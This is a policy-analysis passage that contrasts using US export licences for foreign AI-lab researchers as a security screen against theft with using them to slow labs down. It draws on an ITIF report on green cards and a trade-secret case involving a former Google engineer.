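### A rule for security and a rule for braking

An official who wants to prevent theft has to judge whether a particular researcher is likely to pass the technology on, and most applicants will be unlikely to. If BIS refused one application in twenty, far more than it has in the past, the middle lab would lose eight or nine of its 170 researchers. By the earlier formula, that would set the lab back by about a day at most over six months.

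An official who wants to slow the lab has to refuse most of the 170, including Canadians with no connection to a hostile government. She is trying to keep out people who are both trustworthy and useful, so better evidence about an applicant wouldn't help her. If BIS screened more carefully for theft, it would slow the labs less, because it would let more of the trustworthy applicants through.

Leaving an application undecided would slow a lab as much as refusing it, but BIS would learn nothing about the applicant while it waited. If the aim is security, BIS should decide quickly, so that the lab can put cleared staff back to work and watch the few who remain a concern.

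The two aims conflict most over people who already know the lab's secrets. An engineer who has spent three years with the training code is probably less of a risk in California, with a good job and a green card on the way, than in Beijing looking for work. *China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, proposes a faster route to green cards for foreign graduates with advanced degrees in subjects such as computer science. That would help keep such people in the United States, though each new green card would exempt its holder from the licensing rule.

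Using licences to slow the labs would shut out a foreign employee and give her a reason to leave with whatever she remembered. Rongshu's chairman asked Ding about confidentiality, and Ding replied that it covered Google's documents but not what an employee knew after leaving the job. American law can protect a memorised trade secret, but enforcing it against an engineer who had moved to Beijing would be very hard.
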